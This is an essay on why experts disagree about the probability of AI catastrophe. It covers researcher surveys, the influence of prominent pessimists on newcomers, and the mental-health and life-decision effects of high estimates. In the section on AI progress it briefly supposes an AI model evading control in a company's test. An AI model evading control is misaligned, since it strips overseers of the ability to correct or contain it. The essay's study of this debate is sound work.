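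*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Most of the safety researchers among them came from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. But the safety researchers' average comes from only about ten people, and those who think others exaggerate the risk seldom apply for a safety fellowship. Field also didn't ask respondents for their P(doom).

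Kestin and Soares asked people the same question before and after the Harvard event. Beforehand, people who had heard a lot about the danger and people who had heard little gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who had heard less tended to give higher estimates than those who had heard more. Kestin and Soares concluded that the event had created this difference.

The first set of answers does not rule out an effect from exposure to the arguments. Someone who knew little about AI risk may have come to a talk called "Everyone Dies" only because she was already frightened, while a well-informed person may have come to hear a speaker she disagreed with. Such differences could hide an effect in the wider population. The event is still the most direct evidence that a founder can raise newcomers' estimates, although ten self-described experts are too few to represent established researchers.

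### AI researchers at large

Most people who work on AI don't work on AI safety, and as a group they are much less worried than the founders. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. Assuming high-level machine intelligence arrives at some point, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that its long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The mean was 9%. Still, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

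Specialists in existential risk can also give estimates far below the founders'. In a 2022 forecasting project that Grace and colleagues cite, 15 such specialists gave a median estimate of 4.75% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave a median of 0.38%. These figures exclude outcomes in which people survive but lose control, so they should be lower than the same groups' P(doom).

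The evidence is mixed on whether less experienced researchers worry more about AI. In the 2022 round of the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers with five years of experience or less were more worried than their seniors, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Marius Hobbhahn, who had talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety, also found less experienced academics more sympathetic. But in the much larger 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome.

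Someone with three years in machine learning may never have encountered the founders' arguments. Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although Yudkowsky took the idea for granted in his 2022 list. So if junior researchers really were more worried in 2022, the founders' influence is unlikely to fully explain it.

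Researchers who knew more about safety tended to worry more. Field found that 41% of people less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only 15% of those who knew the term fairly well agreed. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The analysis of the 2022 survey also found more concern among researchers who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence.

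These patterns could arise because good arguments persuade people, because people who are already afraid read more, or because readers defer to the writers. The patterns are also fairly weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

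Field also tested persuasion directly by randomly assigning each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. People became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so Field could have missed a small effect. The result fits the Harvard event, where people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least.

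Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. He thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of people who fear AI, and that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. If many sceptics declined for the same reasons, the published average is too high. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates.

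Dietterich's objection matters less when comparing junior with senior researchers, or one year with another, provided that the wording affects everyone similarly. Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The repeated surveys offer a rare chance to follow opinion over time, but their published results don't show what respondents had read about AI risk or whom they trusted.

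### How much AI itself could explain

Newcomers who became more pessimistic after 2022 may have been reacting to advances in AI, to Yudkowsky's warnings or to both. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, around the time that Yudkowsky made his case on podcasts and in *TIME*.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues show what happened among AI researchers at large:

| What respondents estimated | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
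|---|---|---|
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of arriving | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that its effect is extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance that its effect is extremely bad | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad effect | 48% | 38% |

The researchers came to expect powerful AI 13 years sooner, but their mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad effect fell by about a third. So rapid progress doesn't automatically make people expect disaster, and a year of publicity for the founders' warnings didn't raise this group's estimates. But the researchers gave these estimates assuming that high-level machine intelligence would arrive eventually. A researcher who now thought it likely to come in her lifetime could have become much more worried about her own future without changing her answer.

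Other experts say faster progress would make them more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. Experts thought faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt.

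News about AI can therefore raise someone's estimate of the risk without the founders' influence, but how far it rises depends on what she already believes. Suppose two readers both put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, then raise it to 80% after a run of impressive new models. The first accepts the median expert's figures, while the second believes, from reading the founders, that rapid progress would have a 95% chance of causing catastrophe.

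| Reader | Chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid | Chance if progress is slow | Overall estimate before the new models | Overall estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the experts' figures | 10% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Accepts the founders' argument | 95% | 2% | 21% | 76% |

Both readers learned the same thing about AI, but the first reader's estimate rose by about 5 percentage points and the second's by about 56. Most of the second reader's increase depends on a belief she had taken from the founders earlier. A yearly survey would record the increase just after the new models came out, so progress in AI would look like the whole cause. Separate questions about how likely rapid progress is and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened could reveal the effect of the earlier belief.

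At the 2026 summit, leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. But the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6% of the variation in their estimates. Most of the disagreement must come from something else, such as how hard they think alignment is. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* likewise attributes only a modest part of a recent increase in the writer's estimate to new evidence, even though the past year had strengthened their expectation of fast progress.

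AI companies' actions can also cause alarm. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took Anthropic's decision to withhold an AI model called Mythos as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable.

An employee who watched a model evade control in a test would have a reason to worry that doesn't depend on Yudkowsky or Soares. The founders might also have little influence on a newcomer who became frightened after hearing about the test, although she would be deferring to the employee if she couldn't see the results herself. But an employee can oppose releasing a model without expecting it to kill everyone, and an employee who already knew the founders' arguments might find the same test result more frightening than a colleague who didn't.

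The months between Yudkowsky's list of lethalities in June 2022 and the release of ChatGPT in November were the best time to measure the effect of his essays, before AI became front-page news. Researchers could have compared newcomers surveyed in those months with newcomers surveyed before April, with much less AI news to account for than in later surveys. Clarke and McCaffary surveyed forum users that October and asked whom they trusted, but their questions were about when advanced AI would arrive.

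## Effects on motivation, mental health and life decisions

In April 2022, a reader commented that Yudkowsky's "dignity" essay had "literally brought me to tears". The reader found it hard to live with the idea that humanity is doomed and wanted guidance on coping. Other readers felt motivated to act. One had also read the Alignment Research Center's report on getting an AI to reveal what it knows, and thought the report's strategy wouldn't work. This reader concluded that nobody knew what to do and decided to try to solve alignment themselves. They set aside four days to begin, probably with how to define human values mathematically. They lived in Europe, knew of no suitable employer there and expected the work to remain a hobby. Another reader also decided not to leave the problem to the experts, but was in good spirits. This reader wrote that Yudkowsky "is not a god" and that they themselves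 might live to see a utopia.

The word "dignity" troubled others besides Ladish. An EA Forum user was upset to see it again in a later post by Soares. Another participant apologised but pointed out that the word motivates some readers as strongly as it discourages others. This participant suggested that if Soares and Yudkowsky kept using it, someone could explain how to make a web browser replace it with something sillier.

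The reader who was relieved by Christiano's 20% estimate in June had talked to several people who were "pretty down" after Yudkowsky's recent posts. A one in five chance of losing control to AI would frighten most people who had never thought about it, so the reader must have been relieved because they had feared a higher chance.

The reader who cried guessed that roughly 10 to 40% of AI researchers were "hurt pretty badly" by such ideas, but admitted knowing little about their state of mind. Nobody can work out the true share from the comments, because people who weren't much affected had little reason to comment.

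### How a high estimate could affect someone

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours recorded a podcast episode about the strain of working on dangers such as AI and pandemics. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, had spoken to therapists who treat people in this work. They described a constant low-level sense of emergency, in which people keep checking the news and feel unable to slow down. In her summary of the episode, Rodriguez (2026) describes fear as an alarm suited to short bursts of drastic action. Her guest, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, said that staying in this state of alarm for long harms both health and work.

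Greenberg compared people who follow every piece of AI news to a friend of his who is afraid of flying. The friend flies regularly but checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful. He learns only that flying is safe when he has been vigilant and the sky is clear, not that it is safe in general. Rodriguez pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because flying is safe and advanced AI may not be. Even so, reading every story about AI doesn't make anyone safer.

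Therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against what they fear. Greenberg thought this was unhelpful for people who have studied AI risk, because they have already weighed the evidence and still find it alarming. It might be more helpful for a newcomer who took her estimate from someone else and never examined the arguments. Once she examines them, she may find that her own estimate is 20% rather than 95%.

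A very high estimate can also make effort seem futile. Greenberg thinks depression tends to set in when people feel that nothing they could do has any value. In behavioural activation, one of the most effective treatments, they list what they usually enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy it now, do it and compare. Most enjoy it more than they predicted, and they don't have to settle whether life has meaning. Similarly, some people in a survey by Greenberg's team said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem they feared.

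People who still believe nothing will help may leave the field. One LessWrong commenter argued that working on AI safety makes sense only for someone who thinks researchers can learn from feedback, which sets "a soft ceiling on how doomy you can be". The commenter mentioned a person who had left for other worthwhile work. If many do the same, the people who stay will look more hopeful than those who joined. This is the opposite of the selection effect that makes the field look pessimistic.

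Climate campaigners have faced the same problem. An activist with the protest group Scientist Rebellion told the tearful reader that despair had become a primary threat to the movement, because some members were so depressed, even suicidal, that they could no longer act. The group responded with training and dedicated teams. It asked members which useful activities they found rewarding and could keep up for another decade. The activist said this was working and that people didn't need optimism to find the kind of hope that leads to action.

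The approach may not transfer fully to AI. Climate campaigners can win partial victories, since a smaller rise in temperature does less damage. But someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try expects partial success to end in extinction. Climate campaigners also have many more people around them who share their fear. In a 2026 EA Forum discussion, one person described thinking about AI safety outside the San Francisco Bay Area as "a bit crazymaking" because so few people around them understood.

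Fear can also turn into urgency. Ruby, a LessWrong writer, published *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* in April 2022 for people alarmed by the "dignity" essay and a run of impressive AI results. A layperson replied that LessWrong users seemed to be telling them to quit their job, take out loans and rush through an advanced degree in machine learning. The layperson had no way to judge whether this was right. Others replied that grants were available for such training, that many useful jobs didn't need the degree, and that careers advisers could help. Ruby said that anyone about to borrow money for this should first be quite convinced, and that the apparent majority view on LessWrong wasn't strong enough evidence.

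Another reader accepted the "dignity" essay's bleak forecast but not its ethics, and drew a more reckless conclusion. This person wrote, "A cornered rat should always fight," and proposed wiring an electrode into a researcher's pleasure centres, with a colleague at the controls and free access to methamphetamine and LSD. Yudkowsky advised the reader to "exhale, step back" and not to harm the reputations of people doing careful work.

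Guilt also affects everyday choices. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality had talked to a few hundred people as they came to take the arrival of superhuman AI seriously. She thought this often disrupted their lives more than losing a childhood religion. For example, someone who used to buy hot cocoa without thinking might now agonise over each cup, because the money could go towards saving the world. Others could no longer enjoy a day at the beach except as a way to avoid burnout. A respondent to Greenberg's survey wrote that the feeling of "I did enough today" almost never arrives, because the need is effectively unlimited.

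### Pensions and children

One writer recalls meeting an alignment researcher who said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. For weeks afterwards, the writer wondered whether to pay less into their own.

Whether this makes sense depends on how close to certain the researcher is. Suppose a woman of 30 saves $1,000 until she is 65 and earns 4% a year after inflation. If she survives to collect it, she will have about $3,950. Multiplying that by her chance of avoiding doom gives the expected value of her savings:

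| Her chance of doom before 65 | Expected value of $1,000 saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | $3,750 |
| 20% | $3,160 |
| 50% | $1,970 |
| 75% | $990 |
| 99% | $40 |

Even at a 50% chance of doom, she can expect to get back almost twice what she put in. She can expect to lose money by saving only if she puts that chance above about 75%. This calculation leaves out other ways that AI could make her savings worthless or unnecessary, and it treats a dollar at 65 as worth the same to her as a dollar at 30. But it shows why a newcomer risks much more by adopting an estimate of 99% than one of 20%. The higher estimate would give her a reason to stop saving, and if she does and the estimate is wrong, she will be poor in old age.

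The therapists who spoke to Rodriguez said many of their clients also struggle to decide whether to have children, where to live and how much to give away. A high P(doom) is one reason. Another is that children take time from work the clients think could save lives, so someone who expects the next few years to be the most important of her career may put off having them even if she thinks humanity will probably survive. Rodriguez had felt this conflict herself and decided to have a child. She said she had to grieve for the part of her that wanted to work 80 hours a week.

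### What surveys have measured

Greenberg's survey is the fullest recent source on the wellbeing of people who work on such problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged about 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They chose from a list of psychological difficulties related to their work, and the median respondent picked six. The most common was trouble switching off (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Just over half said these difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. Few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

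The difficulties most directly linked to expecting doom were less common. 29% reported hopelessness or depression, which the survey combined into one item, and 22% reported a fear of death, their own or other people's. In the written answers, about 9% mentioned death unprompted.

Greenberg's respondents included people who worked on animal welfare and on building the effective altruism movement, so many of their difficulties may have been unrelated to AI. People who were struggling may also have been more willing to answer. Greenberg didn't report whether respondents with a higher P(doom) had more difficulties.

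An EA Forum user doubted that extinction was the main cause even among people in AI safety. They thought it was flattering to blame distress on the importance of one's work, when long hours, competition for status and insecure jobs could produce much the same results. With GPT's help, the user found figures for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers:

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
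|---|---|---|
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts (302 Australian doctoral students) |
| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 24% had clinically significant symptoms (15,626 doctoral students in nine studies) |
| Loneliness | 32%, including isolation | 24% were severely lonely (222 doctoral researchers in Berlin, during the pandemic) |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns (7,600 postdocs) |

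The questions differ too much to show which group is worse off, but the answers suggest that ambitious young people can be about this unhappy without expecting the world to end.

Another participant replied that academics have low pay and little job security, while AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as distressed, fear of catastrophe could explain why. The first user answered that newcomers to AI safety often lack secure jobs too. One estimate put the full-time staff of AI safety organisations in 2025 at about 1,100, while people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine such fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one. A newcomer can therefore spend her first years applying for one temporary place after another, which would wear down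 even someone with a P(doom) of 1%.

Burnout is visible among new arrivals. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a fair amount of burnout at Constellation, a shared office where the writer spent the summer of 2026 on a residency. Other residents raised similar concerns, and the writer wondered whether the field thinks as carefully about people after they join as it does about recruiting them. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field reports that their problems go well beyond despair about doom. The therapist changed the cases so that nobody could recognise the clients, so readers can't check or count the cases.

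Some of this distress predates the founders' bluntest essays. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* describes 352 responses, in which depression and anxiety were the most common problems. The organisers wanted to learn about the experiences of people who were struggling, not to measure how many there were, so their figures can't show whether the problems became more common after 2022.

Academic studies of "AI anxiety" are little help here because they mostly measure other worries. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* pools studies that used a 2019 questionnaire, whose four parts cover anxiety about learning to use AI, losing work to it, and people's ignorance about it, as well as fear of AI itself. None is specifically about extinction, so a nurse could score highly because she expects a machine to replace her.

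Even if researchers found that people with a high P(doom) were more anxious, the anxiety might have come first. One LessWrong user knew two people caught in a spiral of fear about the environment. The user suspected that they had an anxiety disorder or something like it, and that the environment served as "camouflage" that kept them from seeking help. If the same happens with AI, anxious people will be more likely to adopt the founders' estimates, and the estimates will look more harmful than they are. To find out which came first, researchers would have to measure people's anxiety before and after they encountered the arguments.

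### Advice on living with the estimate

In the guide, Ruby advised readers to work out their own expectations before joining the general alarm, and to find a way of living with the result that kept them in touch with reality. Ruby told them to be gentle with themselves, since this could take months, and to avoid rash action, because even people with the shortest timelines measured them in years. Ruby also said that anyone planning political action should first talk to others who knew the subject, since a bad move might be impossible to reverse. In a footnote, Ruby leaned towards Yudkowsky's view but warned that there was no broad agreement about P(doom), and that some who disagreed hadn't posted lately.

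This was good advice for someone panicking over a number she had just heard. It was less useful to the layperson who felt pushed into debt, because they couldn't form their own view without knowing which experts to believe. Similarly, another reader no longer trusted the feeling of being persuaded, because they thought skilled bloggers could probably persuade them to devote their life to any of several causes, such as fighting climate change or preventing hyperinflation.

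Three years later, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby stood by the earlier advice but called it "not really a full answer" for someone who expects to lose everyone and everything they value within a decade or two.

A list of mental health resources for people worried about alignment, updated in April 2023, deliberately focused on emotions rather than timelines and probabilities. It was open to additions from readers and included a warning not to use it as a substitute for professional care. Another writer advised anyone cramming AI knowledge out of stress to stop and find useful work further from the front line.

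Valentine, a LessWrong writer, went much further in late 2022. He argued that people who are terrified of AI are often suffering from an older emotional pain, and that thinking about the apocalypse distracts them from it without curing it, much as drink does for an alcoholic. He said they should "get sober" by facing the pain. He saw basically no point in someone working on AI risk until they had dealt with that pain or could reliably stop it from driving their actions.

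One commenter said Valentine's essay would have been "tremendously good advice" for them, both for their wellbeing and to stop them doing harm, though they still thought AI might kill everyone. Richard Ngo agreed that deep fear often leads to bad decisions, but objected to the all-or-nothing choice. He thought people had probably done almost all the important work in history while still coming to terms with their emotions. Several others complained that Valentine had described his own experience as if it were everyone's. Two of them said they had never felt anything like it and still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Another commenter said the essay made them feel awful and helpless, the state it was meant to cure, because they took it to mean they couldn't trust themselves.

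A critic also pointed out that the same argument could be used to dismiss any strong concern. Someone could tell a devoted Red Sox fan that he was addicted to suffering and treat his denial as a symptom. This is a serious flaw if a reader takes Valentine's theory as a reason to lower her P(doom), because the origin of her fear is not evidence about what AI will do. It matters less if she uses the theory only to ask whether she is making decisions out of fear.

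LessWrong readers have asked Yudkowsky how he deals emotionally with the end of the world. He suspected that a more precise answer might not help, but warned them, among other things, against being dramatic and making the problem about themselves. A reader with excessive anxiety replied that nothing Yudkowsky had written seemed to help directly with it.

Greenberg offered more practical suggestions, such as imagining a dial that controls how afraid you are and choosing a setting. Rodriguez had felt that intense fear was the right response to such a large danger, but realised that she would turn hers most of the way down. Greenberg also recommended checking a few trusted news sources instead of constantly scrolling, and acceptance without giving up. For example, a patient who will probably die within a year can admit this and still do everything that might save her.

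Rodriguez copes by focusing on the futures in which her work could make a difference, since she can't help in the others. This is a sensible way to choose between projects as long as she remembers how likely those futures are and avoids the convenient assumptions that Yudkowsky warned about in the "dignity" essay.

When Greenberg asked what had helped most, people who had tried therapy, medication, or talking to friends and family were especially likely to name those. Help can be easy to find. One directory listed 80 providers, yet a coach who had worked in the EA community for nearly five years reported only about a dozen inquiries from the community outside conferences. But someone with a lot of anxiety about AI said such directories hadn't helped much in their search for a therapist.

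### The argument over tone

Some of these harms might be smaller if pessimists wrote more gently. A commenter on Christiano's June 2022 reply thought that Yudkowsky's urgent tone both alerted people to the danger and caused panic and despair, and guessed that it did more good than harm at the time. Christiano wasn't sure. He sympathised with both sides and agreed that a good chance of everyone dying called for some urgency, but he mainly wanted to find out what was likely to happen.

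Another reader thought the problem was Yudkowsky's insults to his readers, which an editor could have removed without changing his pessimism. That seems right. He could have told newcomers that humanity would probably die without telling them that nearly everyone in the field was doing worthless work. The second claim hurts in a different way because it takes away the sense of doing something useful, which Greenberg's respondents described as a remedy.

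An alarming tone can also make people stop listening. One LessWrong user's brother decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky struck him as an alarmist with the air of a cult leader. Someone else replied that far fewer people would have been convinced of the danger without Yudkowsky. Both could easily be true, since he can attract some readers while putting off others.

These effects don't justify hiding an estimate. One reader expected the "dignity" essay to harm some people psychologically but thought its honesty outweighed the harm. Yudkowsky argued that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked about the danger plainly, even though some who overheard them may have panicked. Garfinkel, who feared that high estimates would damage the community, also opposed understating them. Christiano's 20% comforted someone only because they believed he meant it, and low figures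 would stop being reassuring if researchers softened their estimates to protect readers.

Giving an honest estimate of the chance of doom includes saying how uncertain the estimate is. Greenberg thinks that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, and that even a small chance of success gives people something to work for. Ruby's footnote about the lack of agreement was only a few sentences long, and Yudkowsky could have added a similar one to the "dignity" essay without softening his own view.
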